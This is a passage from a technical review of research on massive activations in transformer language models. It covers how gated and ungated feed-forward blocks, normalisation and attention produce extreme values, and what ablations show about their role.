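That last step needs a further condition, because A can have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. If A keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, w = (1, 1) and w′ = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. So alignment is a possible end point of training, but the argument doesn't show that every gated unit must reach it.

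*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In many neurons, the gate and up weights were roughly perpendicular rather than aligned. In some of these neurons, the two weight vectors still seemed to represent the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking.

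To stabilise training, Fishman and colleagues rescale each gated unit's output before rounding and undo the scaling afterwards. This leaves the function unchanged, so the large products remain. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, change the function itself. For a positive gate sum z, they replace SiLU(z) with

z^(m/(√z + 1)) / (1 + e^(−z)), with m = 3

This factor approaches 1 as z grows, so the unit's output eventually grows almost linearly. When both sums are 10, the output is about 53 instead of 100. When both are 100, it is about 350 instead of 10,000.

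Replacing SwiGLU with PowLU narrowed the range of activations and barely affected performance. In a small model with 47 million active parameters, the loss was 1.912 with PowLU and 1.910 with SwiGLU, and two models with 124 billion parameters had similar benchmark scores. In a large FP8 run, SwiGLU led to loss spikes after about 76,200 steps. A clipped version of SwiGLU, which OpenAI's gpt-oss models use, only delayed the spikes, while PowLU avoided them. SwiGLU was stable in a 16-bit format, so the spikes required both large values and FP8's narrow number range. Jiang and colleagues switched to the alternative functions partway through training, so the comparison is less clean than if they had trained each model separately from the start.

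### Extreme values without gates

Gates are not necessary for extreme values. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, trained GPT-2 models, which use ungated GELU neurons, and recorded block outputs of up to 32,889 in the version with 1.6 billion parameters. They explain such values by the way two successive weight matrices combine. If one ignores the activation function, a feed-forward block multiplies its input x first by a matrix A, which leads to the neurons, and then by a matrix B, which leads back to the channels. A singular value decomposition splits A into pairs of an input direction v_i and an output direction u_i, with a gain s_i for each pair. A channel whose row in B is w then receives

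Σ_i s_i · (w·u_i) · (v_i·x)

Each term is the product of a gain, the input's alignment with v_i, and the alignment of the channel's weights with u_i, so it can be very large if both alignments are strong. Liang and colleagues checked this on an output of 880 in an image transformer. The strongest direction had a gain of 18.2 and alignments of −9.18 and −5.62, whose product is about 938. Including GELU lowered the prediction to 884. In these coordinates, a single term accounts for nearly the whole value, although u_i may be spread over many neurons.

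Liang and colleagues found that a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B produced extreme outliers, with values above 1,000, even on random noise, whereas an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. This shows that the trained weights matter and that the input doesn't have to be meaningful text. They conclude, mainly from this comparison, that extreme outliers are independent of the data, but that is too strong because the factor v_i·x depends on the input.

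They also trained models with a penalty on the fourth power of the block outputs. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the largest value during training fell from 32,889 to 19, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 13.84 to 12.39. A model trained with this penalty can therefore predict text well without extreme values.

The two groups got different FP8 results for small ungated models. Fishman and colleagues saw no instability in a GELU model with 125 million parameters, but Liang and colleagues' similar GPT-2 model collapsed. Liang and colleagues ran even the normalisation and the output layer in FP8, which may explain the difference.

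### Depth and heavier tails

Products also accumulate across layers. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and ReLU-like activation functions. For a fixed input, they proved that the value X of a unit in layer ℓ satisfies, after rescaling,

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a · exp(−x^(2/ℓ))

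for some constant a. The bound is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second, and heavier than exponential from the third layer on. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the effect with a simulated network of 100 layers.

An upper bound alone doesn't prove that the tails are this heavy. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, supplied the matching lower bound for any finite width. Their proof treats sums and products separately. Suppose the tails of several variables fall roughly as exp(−x^β), each with its own β. The sum has the smallest β among its terms, provided that the terms don't systematically cancel. For a product of independent symmetric variables, the reciprocals add up:

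1/β = 1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + …

A Gaussian has β = 2. Adding Gaussians leaves β at 2, while multiplying two gives 1 and multiplying three gives 2/3. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by new random weights, so β falls to 2/ℓ at layer ℓ. The theorems don't cover gated units, but if the two sums that a gated unit multiplies are independent and Gaussian, the product rule gives β = 1 within a single layer.

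These results describe how a unit's value varies when the weights are redrawn at random and the input stays fixed, whereas an interpretability researcher keeps the trained weights fixed and varies the text. The effect also weakens in wider layers, because with suitably scaled weights the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the layers become infinitely wide.

Normalisation makes the 2018 paper's result even less relevant to transformers. RMSNorm without learned scales gives every input vector the same length, so summing a vector's channels with independent Gaussian weights gives an exactly Gaussian result. This holds at any depth, so the pre-activations of an untrained transformer with RMSNorm don't become heavier-tailed in deeper layers. The paper's remark that normalisation leaves the tails unchanged can't be right for RMSNorm, because RMSNorm divides each vector by a number computed from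 that same vector. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain heavy tails in the neurons of a trained transformer.

### Four ways for a gated neuron to be active

Gates also make activations harder to interpret. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, but in a gated unit the gate sum and the up sum can each be positive or negative. When the gate sum is negative, SiLU returns a small negative number, so the activation has the opposite sign to the up sum. So a positive activation can mean either that both sums are positive or that both are negative.

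In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that collects the strongest examples separately for each combination of signs. They ran the model OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens and kept 16 examples per combination. They describe one neuron in the last layer whose output weights point towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next word. Its gate and up weights both point away from "again".

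| Gate sum | Up sum | Activation | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | up to 3.48 | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | down to −5.12 | next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | up to 1.58 | "again" is often the next word or a plausible one |
| negative | positive | weakly negative | no obvious pattern |

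In 67.7 percent of activations, the gate sum was positive and the up sum was negative. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two sums to usually have the same sign, because the gate and up weights are very similar. The signs can be opposite if the input has a large component along the difference between the two weight vectors.

The clearest pattern appears when the gate and up sums are both negative, which happens on about 17 percent of tokens. A typical example is the token "once", as in "once again". These activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest values would contain only the examples without an obvious pattern. A small activation can also come from a large up sum. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate requires an up sum below about −5.6.

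## Where do the largest values in the residual stream come from?

Several groups have traced the massive activations in trained models to particular blocks and weights. In standard models, a handful of neurons in one or two early feed-forward blocks write nearly the whole value at once. Values also build up gradually over many blocks in some models, but the clearest cases are models that researchers built without ordinary feed-forward blocks. Gated units can turn ordinary sums into extreme values, but this alone doesn't show that trained models produce their massive activations this way.

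### Rise, plateau and cancellation

Sun and colleagues (2026) track the three largest channel values through every block of several Llama and Qwen models. The values rise abruptly near the start of the network, stay almost constant through the middle, and drop back to normal near the end. They call a token with massive activations a "spike token".

This shape comes from the outputs of a few blocks. Before the rise, the values of a spike token are about as large as those of other tokens. One or two "step-up" blocks then output extreme values in a few channels, and the residual stream carries them through the following layers. Near the end of the network, "step-down" blocks output values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. Qwen3-8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Its step-up block is number 14, a feed-forward block,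 and its step-down blocks are numbers 70 and 72.

Sun and colleagues found that the intermediate blocks' contributions to the affected channels are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activation itself. Because the residual stream is a sum over blocks, such small contributions could still add up. In Qwen3-8B, 55 blocks lie between the step-up block and the first step-down block. If each added one hundredth of the original value with the same sign, the total would grow by 55 percent. The massive activation stays nearly constant across these blocks, so their contributions must be smaller than that or mostly cancel.

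### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Sun and colleagues derive the size of the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B from the weights of the step-up block. Let w_u and w′_u be the gate and up weights of neuron u, and let v_uk be the entry for channel k in its output vector. For a normalised input h, the block adds the following value to channel k:

y_k = Σ_u v_uk · SiLU(w_u·h) · (w′_u·h)

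For spike tokens, SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the vector of gate sums. The derivation therefore replaces SiLU(z) with z:

y_k ≈ Σ_u v_uk · (w_u·h) · (w′_u·h) = hᵀ U_k h, with U_k = Σ_u v_uk · w_u w′_uᵀ

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of channels. The order of the two channels in a product doesn't matter, so the symmetric matrix S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2 gives the same result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors s_m of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_m, which turn the quadratic form into a sum of squares:

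y_k ≈ Σ_m λ_m · (s_m·h)²

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so this sum has 4,096 terms. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others, which leaves a single important term:

y_k ≈ λ · (s·h)² = λ · d · cos²θ

Here d is the number of channels, and θ is the angle between the input and the dominant eigenvector s. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives h a length of √d once the learned scales are folded into the weights. The paper prints the final expression as λ·√d·cos θ, which omits the square. For d = 4,096 and a perfectly aligned input, λ should be multiplied by 4,096, but the printed expression multiplies it by 64.

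Squaring the cosine makes the block very selective. For an input in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output is about λ. The output rises to 1,024·λ at a cosine of 0.5 and 4,096·λ at full alignment.

A single neuron with aligned gate and up weights is enough to produce a dominant eigenvalue. If neuron u supplies nearly all of y_k, the non-zero eigenvalues of S_k are

v_uk · (w_u·w′_u ± |w_u|·|w′_u|) / 2

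When the two weight vectors are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and the other is v_uk·|w_u|·|w′_u|. When they are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs, so neither dominates. Sun and colleagues found nearly parallel gate and up weights in the relevant neurons, together with unusually large output weights. Fishman and colleagues saw the same kind of alignment develop during training. A shared neuron would also explain why the affected channels become large together and keep almost fixed ratios, because they all depend on the same direction s and only the output weight v_uk differs.

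An input also has to point along s, and the first token of a text nearly always does after the early layers. It can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each attention head applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues argue that this map turns the token's vector towards s, whatever the token is. Full stops and line breaks later in a text can also come to point along s, because several early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

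Models differ in which tokens have massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop but not at an ordinary first token. When the text began with a special beginning-of-text marker, they appeared at the marker instead of the full stop. The full stop's massive activations therefore depend on earlier text, even though no earlier token needs to supply their content.

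### One channel and one neuron

The quadratic form is consistent with s combining thousands of channels or lying almost entirely along one. Mao and colleagues argue that it lies along one. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five randomly chosen tokens and compared the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward block in its second layer, where massive activations first appear. In one example, channel 894 was 8.807 at the first token, while all of that token's other channels were below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.763 and 1.029. If the output grows with the square of this channel, the first token's output is at least 73 times as large as that of any other token in the example.

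Mao and colleagues tested whether the channel causes the massive activations by giving the block random inputs. They drew each channel's value from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a random sign, then swapped the largest value into a chosen channel. The output had massive activations when they chose channel 894, but not when they chose channel 0 or channel 1742. Making the tails heavier, which increased the maximum in channel 894, raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. The other channels contained only noise, so a large value in channel 894 is sufficient to produce massive activations.

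The weights explain why this channel has such a strong effect. Write the input as a value x in channel i plus a fixed remainder. When x becomes very large, neurons with a negative gate weight for channel i close, and every other neuron's activation approaches x² times the product of its gate and up weights for that channel. The block's output therefore approaches

x² · Σ_u α_u · ω_u

where ω_u is neuron u's output vector scaled to length 1. For an open neuron, the coefficient α_u is the product of its two weights for channel i and the original length of its output vector. For a closed neuron, it is zero.

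Neuron 1417 has the 0.9998 share for channel 894 described in the first section. The limiting output is almost parallel to this neuron's output vector, which has most of its length in a few channels. Mao and colleagues used entropy to measure how concentrated the coefficients were for each of the 2,048 input channels. Channel 894 had the most concentrated coefficients, while the average for all channels corresponds to about 450 equally important neurons.

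Channel 894 has a large effect because its value is high and the weights strongly favour it. The value of 8.8 would not be enough by itself. Suppose the other 2,047 channels typically had a size of 0.5, and all weights had size 1 and random signs. The other channels would then contribute a sum of typical size 22.6, well above the 8.8 from channel 894.

Another experiment suggests that the other channels still matter. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token in ten natural sentences and measured how much of later tokens' attention went to the first token in the next layer. In many models, one token receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token normally received 89 percent of the attention, and that share stayed the same when channel 894 was set to −2.5 or higher, including zero. Below about −7.5, the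 share fell to 46 percent and the massive activations disappeared.

If channel 894 alone determined the output, setting it to zero should have removed the massive activations. The rest of the first token's vector apparently also pushes the important neuron in the same direction. If the collapse happens when the neuron's gate sum becomes negative, the other channels contribute roughly as much to the sum as raising channel 894 by 2.5 to 7.5 would, and channel 894 supplies 54 to 78 percent of the original sum. This estimate is uncertain because attention may stay high even after the massive activation has become much smaller.

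### Where the two accounts differ

The derivation for LLaMA2-7B assumes that SiLU leaves the gate sums of the first token nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues also tested this assumption in six models by comparing the vector of gate sums before and after SiLU. A cosine and a length ratio close to 1 support the assumption.

| Model | Layer | Triggering channel | Trigger | Dominant neurons | Cosine | Length ratio |
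|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | high value | 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | high value | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | low value | 3 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | low value | 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | low value | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | high value | 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately satisfies the assumption. DeepSeek-R1-8B comes close, but the two Qwen-based models clearly violate it. In those two, SiLU removes most of the gate vector, so a quadratic form over all neurons would include many that are closed.

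This disagreement is smaller than it may seem, because the test covers all neurons in the block, while the massive activation depends on only a few. If those few have large positive gate sums, SiLU hardly changes the sums, and the neurons' outputs still grow quadratically. Mao and colleagues' formula also contains x². The main correction is to include only open neurons in the sum, which explains why each model has a triggering direction. The full quadratic form gives the same output for h and −h, but in the experiment with channel 894, a strongly negative value eliminated the massive activations.

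The single-channel account can be a special case of the quadratic amplifier. If one neuron dominates and its gate and up weights both lie mostly along channel i, then the dominant eigenvector s does too, and both accounts predict the same output.

It is less certain how far the extreme concentration in LLaMA-3.2-1B generalises. In the other five models, Mao and colleagues selected the three neurons with the largest coefficients, then discarded any whose output vector did not match the observed massive activations, so they could not have found more than three neurons. They also acknowledge that a few models behave more diffusely and may need an explanation involving several channels.

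### Normalisation and unusually large weights

The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block also helps amplify the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, where massive activations emerge in layer 7. In that layer, the RMSNorm's output vector is much longer for the first token than for other tokens. Without learned scales, RMSNorm would give all tokens vectors of the same length, so the difference must come from the scales. The first token's vector does have more of its squared length in the channels with the largest scales.

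Shi and colleagues measure how concentrated each vector in the feed-forward block is by calculating 1/N, where N is the effective number of contributing components. The gap in 1/N between the first token and the others is largest in layer 7 at all three steps of the block (the gate, the up-projection and the output).

Shi and colleagues then removed each component in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still developed high values in the intermediate layers, but these faded in deeper layers. The feed-forward block is therefore the main source of a lasting massive activation, and RMSNorm increases its size. Other parts of the network can still produce elevated values without that layer's feed-forward block, which qualifies the paper's claim that massive activations start in a single layer.

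The exact layer where the largest values emerge isn't always clear. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues identify layer 7, which agrees with the step-up block found by Sun and colleagues. But for Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues identify layer 6, while Mao and colleagues find layer 2 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Fine-tuning may have changed the layer, or the two methods may identify different stages of the values' growth.

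*House of Cards* followed the beginning-of-text marker through the early layers and found massive activations in a feed-forward block's neurons before they reached the residual stream. This suggests that the block's gate and up weights help produce the large values, along with the output weights that write to the stream.

Some of these output weights are "super weights", the term Yu, Wang and colleagues used in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) for individual weights whose removal severely damages a model. Sun and colleagues connect super weights to massive activations. They found near-parallel gate and up weights in LLaMA2-7B and cite the 2024 paper for the same pattern.

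*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measured the activations that such weights multiply in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 100 prompts. The selected high activations averaged 41 and 52 times the mean activation in layers 2 and 3, and 50 times in layer 21. In most of the 24 layers, the ratio was only 5 to 10. Ratios above 1 are expected because the researchers selected high activations. The peaks are more informative because their positions near the beginning and end of the network match an early block that creates massive activations and a late one that cancels them.

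### When large values accumulate gradually

Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each to see which parts of the architecture matter. The standard model used SwiGLU and normalised the input of each block. In the others, they changed either the feed-forward blocks or the normalisation. They measured each model's largest activation and its perplexity (lower is better).

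| Architecture | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model with SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks without gates | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 10.8 |
| Additional RMSNorm on each block's output (sandwich) | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 10.0 |
| Sandwich variant with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |

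The GELU model reached nearly the same peak as the SwiGLU model, also within a single step. A gated unit can therefore produce a massive activation by multiplying two sums, but this multiplication isn't necessary. An ungated block can have a similar effect if its two weight matrices strongly amplify the same direction, as in Liang and colleagues' analysis.

The linear and attention-only models are the best evidence for the aggregation claim. The components that replace the feed-forward layers in these models cannot produce such large jumps, and Sun and colleagues report that the values accumulate gradually over layers. Such a model with 7 billion parameters has 64 blocks. If all of them contributed equally to the linear model's peak of 688, each would add only about 11. No single contribution would be massive, and the effective number of contributors over blocks would be 64.

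This supports only a weaker form of the claim that high activations come mainly from summing many inputs. If 64 contributions of 11 had random signs, their sum would typically be about 88. To approach 688, nearly all of them must have the same sign in the same channel, so the model must have learned to align them. The sum also runs over a few dozen blocks rather than thousands of unrelated inputs. If the largest values occur at the first token, as they do in standard models, a shared cause is easy to identify, because attention is a fixed linear map at that position in every block.

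The largest values in the sandwich model may also come from accumulation. Its extra RMSNorm limits each value in a block's output to 64 times the learned scale, where 64 is the square root of the model's 4,096 channels. If all scales were 1, reaching 520 would take at least eight blocks, even with a small contribution from the initial value. Larger scales would reduce that number.

DynamicTanh limits each channel separately instead of dividing the whole vector by one number. Models with DynamicTanh or the query-key variant have low peaks, which shows that a model can predict text about as well without values in the thousands. When Sun and colleagues gave each attention head a gate that depends on the current hidden state, the peak also fell, to 186, with unchanged perplexity.

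These peak sizes also depend on the training settings, so small differences between models aren't strong evidence. Changing only the learning rate in the standard model produced peaks from 1,447 to 3,818, and turning off weight decay raised the peak to 12,275. The gap between SwiGLU and GELU is well within this range. The linear and attention-only models have peaks below the range, which makes the distinction between a sudden jump and gradual accumulation more convincing.

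### When massive activations form in training

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* found no massive activations at initialisation in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that a large number of inputs is not enough to create them, because training does not change the number of inputs. The study then compared the largest activation with the median at checkpoints throughout training, averaging over ten text sequences.

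In most middle layers, the ratio rose approximately logarithmically until training ended at step 143,000. In the first few and last few layers, it often peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. By the end, the largest ratio in the model was 83 for Pythia-14M, 2,350 for Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 for Pythia-12B. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* describes both kinds of curve with one formula:

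f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and the five constants A, λ, γ, t₀ and K differ between layers. The constant λ is a decay rate, not an eigenvalue. When λ is close to zero, the curve keeps rising logarithmically during training; when λ is larger, the curve peaks and then falls. The formula explained 98.4 percent of the variance on average over 188 layers. This close fit shows that the change during training is smooth, but a flexible curve with five constants doesn't explain its cause.

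The study also tested how well the architecture predicts these constants. For K, the eventual ratio, the best model explained about 85 percent of the variance on held-out layers. K tended to be higher in models with fewer attention heads relative to the number of channels. Pythia models vary little in their proportions, so this correlation alone is weak evidence, but an experiment by Sun and colleagues supports it. With the total size of all heads held constant, 512 small heads gave a peak of 1,205 and 32 large heads gave 3,818. Using only 16 heads lowered the peak slightly, to 3,429.

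More training does not always increase the absolute size of the largest activations. When Sun and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848 while perplexity improved. The Pythia study measures the largest activation relative to the median, so the two results are compatible if the median fell by a larger proportion. The results may also differ because of architecture or training schedule.

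### Repeated spikes in hybrid models

Hybrid models, which alternate between full and linear attention, offer another test of whether massive activations grow simply because the residual stream sums the outputs of more blocks. Full attention, the ordinary kind, compares each token with all earlier ones. Linear attention updates a fixed-size memory with each token, so long texts take less computation to process.

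In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested five types of linear attention at two model sizes. When one layer in 12 used full attention, the tracked token's largest activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases. The values usually dropped again between full-attention layers. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

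The separate spikes merged into plateaus as full-attention layers became more frequent. In 1.3-billion-parameter models that combine Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, with full attention, the values in the layers between spikes averaged 18 percent of the neighbouring spikes' height when one layer in 12 used full attention, 27 percent at one in six and 78 percent at one in three. In a model that uses only full attention, the values stay high through most of the network. The long plateau in ordinary transformers is thus the limiting case of a repeated cycle in which the model creates a spike, uses it in attention and cancels it.

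Su and colleagues also trained 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The spike moved with that layer. With full attention at layer 12, the spike was already visible after 1 billion training tokens. The model learned to create massive activations where full attention would use them, whereas if they resulted from accumulating contributions with depth, their position should depend mainly on how many blocks came before. In trained hybrids, deleting the four largest values before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22 to 64 percent relative to the unmodified models.

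### How many contributors does a massive activation have?

Most ways of counting the contributors to a massive activation in a standard model give a number close to 1. Counting blocks in Qwen3-8B gives about 1.01 if each intermediate block contributes one hundredth as much as the step-up block. In a model with two equally strong step-up blocks, the number would be about 2.

The neuron count for LLaMA-3.2-1B is the 1.0004 calculated earlier, though it may be somewhat higher at channel 894's actual value of 8.8. For each of the other models, the count would be 2 or 3 if the two or three identified neurons contributed equally. These are minimum estimates because the selection method excludes all but three neurons in advance.

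The first position has exactly one source token, itself, because no earlier token exists. Full stops and line breaks later in the text can receive information from other tokens, but they reach the direction that triggers the largest values by attending mostly to themselves.

The number of input channels that contribute to the sum is less certain. The values of 8.8 in channel 894 and below 2 elsewhere do not determine N, because each term in the neuron's sum also includes a weight. The overwriting experiment suggests that channel 894 supplies more than half of the gate sum and that other channels supply a substantial remainder. If that remainder were spread evenly over the other 2,047 channels, N would still be almost exactly 1, which is the weakness described earlier. Channel 894's share of the actual sum is more useful here because it shows that one channel dominates but that many small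 contributions may still matter.

The evidence therefore contradicts the strong form of the claim that massive activations in standard transformers come from summing many inputs. A few neurons with unusually large, aligned weights create these activations, mostly in one step, and the residual stream then carries them forward. In the linear and attention-only models, smaller massive activations can build up over many blocks, but only when training has made those blocks add to the residual stream in the same direction.

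## Do massive activations say anything about the token that carries them?

The neurons that write massive activations respond to a single direction in the residual stream, so the only information their output can carry about a token is how strongly its vector points in that direction. In standard language models, that strength depends mostly on the token's position, and the resulting values hardly vary from text to text. A token with massive activations also has thousands of ordinary channels, which may still hold information about the token or its context.

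### Position matters more than identity

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each item in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it became a spike token. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items did. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions, though the paper gives no percentage.

A massive activation at the first position therefore carries almost no information about the token's identity. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items have one there. If all items are equally likely, observing a massive activation rules out only 113 of them, which provides about 0.005 of the roughly 15 bits needed to identify the token. The absence of a massive activation would be more informative, because it would narrow the choice to those 113 items. Most of them are rare characters from scripts with little training data,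 and training has hardly changed their initial vectors.

Massive activations also appear in text that makes no sense. One of the random strings that Mao and colleagues fed to LLaMA-3.2-1B began with the Czech word "stejně", and the massive activations appeared at that token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the effect of the first position to attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed linear map to its vector. This map turns the vector towards the triggering direction s, but it can't do so for every possible vector, because a linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite outputs. For nearly the whole vocabulary to end up near s, the tokens' vectors must already have something in common, or the early feed-forward blocks must help.

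Full stops and line breaks reach s because they attend mostly to themselves in several early heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the learned scales in RMSNorm. The initial vectors of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scales, so they come out of RMSNorm longer than other tokens' vectors. The extra length makes each delimiter attend to itself in those heads, whatever came before it.

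Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by the tokens that have massive activations:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters, and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

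After the first position, a massive activation gives some information about which token carries it. In LLaMA2-7B, the token is a full stop or a line break. But this only narrows the token down to a small class, and position still matters. In Mixtral-8x7B, the words with massive activations mostly come early in texts of 4,096 tokens. Context can matter too, since the digit 2 has massive activations only in certain settings, such as dates.

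Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use these tokens because the tokens carry little meaning that could be lost, and that the early layers first copy whatever meaning the tokens do carry to other positions. The first token is also suitable because every later token can attend to it. These explanations fit the observed locations, but they are hypotheses.

### How normalisation hides the differences between spike tokens

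Spike tokens differ from one another before the massive activations appear, but the blocks that follow receive almost the same input for all of them. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured average massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B. If the token's other 4,094 channels have a typical size of 0.5, the root mean square of the whole vector is about 46. RMSNorm without learned scales then turns the two large values into 55 and −32 and the others into about 0.01. In a token without massive activations, those other channels would be about 1 after normalization.

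The two large values keep nearly the same ratio in all spike tokens, so the normalised vectors are nearly identical. With the numbers above, two spike tokens whose other channels are unrelated have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens pointed in various directions before the step-up block and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues also found that the direction stays stable once massive activations have emerged, which leaves later attention blocks with less varied input.

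A token can keep its content even when the cosine similarity is near 1. The step-up block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the other 4,094 channels keep their earlier values. The middle blocks receive these values at about a hundredth of their usual size. Near the end, the step-down blocks cancel the massive activations, and normalisation then restores the other channels to an ordinary size. The model probably relies on this, because it has to predict the second token of a text from the first.

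### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their mean

If the size of a massive activation carried information that the model uses, replacing it with an average should make predictions worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues first measured how much the values vary across 100 sequences. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest had standard deviations of 141 and 83, or 5.5 percent of their means. In LLaMA2-13B, the figure was about 1 percent. An ordinary position had a standard deviation of 0.3, larger than its mean of 0.2.

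They then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the model continue as usual. The accuracy below is an average over five benchmarks.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
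| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of values near the median to zero did no damage. These interventions show that the models need the massive activations but not the variation in their size. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe the massive activations as bias terms, like the constant b in a linear layer Wx + b.

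Normalisation may explain part of this result. In LLaMA2-7B both massive activations vary by 5.5 percent, but their ratio stays almost fixed, so they seem to grow and shrink together. RMSNorm removes any change in the scale of the whole vector, and these two values make up nearly all of the vector's magnitude. Most of the variation would then not reach the next block, even if it depended on the text.

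The test covers only the size of the values, because each massive activation stays at its original token. Its location could still carry information, such as where the first sentence ends.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. They calculated one mean for massive activations at the first position and another for all later positions, whichever tokens those were. Some of their perplexities on WikiText were:

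| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless in all of these models, but setting them to zero caused anything from almost no damage to collapse. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the damage. It tended to be worst in models where the values rise abruptly, stay level and then fall, but Gemma-7B collapsed without following that pattern. So the finding that massive activations are constant holds more generally than the finding that models need them.

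Every text in these runs began with the same beginning-of-text marker, so a constant value at the first position is less surprising. The original experiments are better evidence about token identity because their texts began with ordinary words.

### Support for attention sinks

Each attention head gives a token a key and a value vector. Later tokens compare their own query vectors with the key to set the attention weights, and the head averages the value vectors with those weights. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that most attention goes to the spike tokens from the third layer on. They split a head's output for token i into two parts:

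Σ_(j in C) a_ij v_j + Σ_(j not in C) a_ij v_j

Here C is the set of spike tokens, v_j is the value vector of token j, and a_ij is the attention weight. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum over C was nearly the same at every token that received it, and was similar for other texts. "Summer" is the most attended word in this text, but it contributes a nearly constant vector that carries almost no information about summer.

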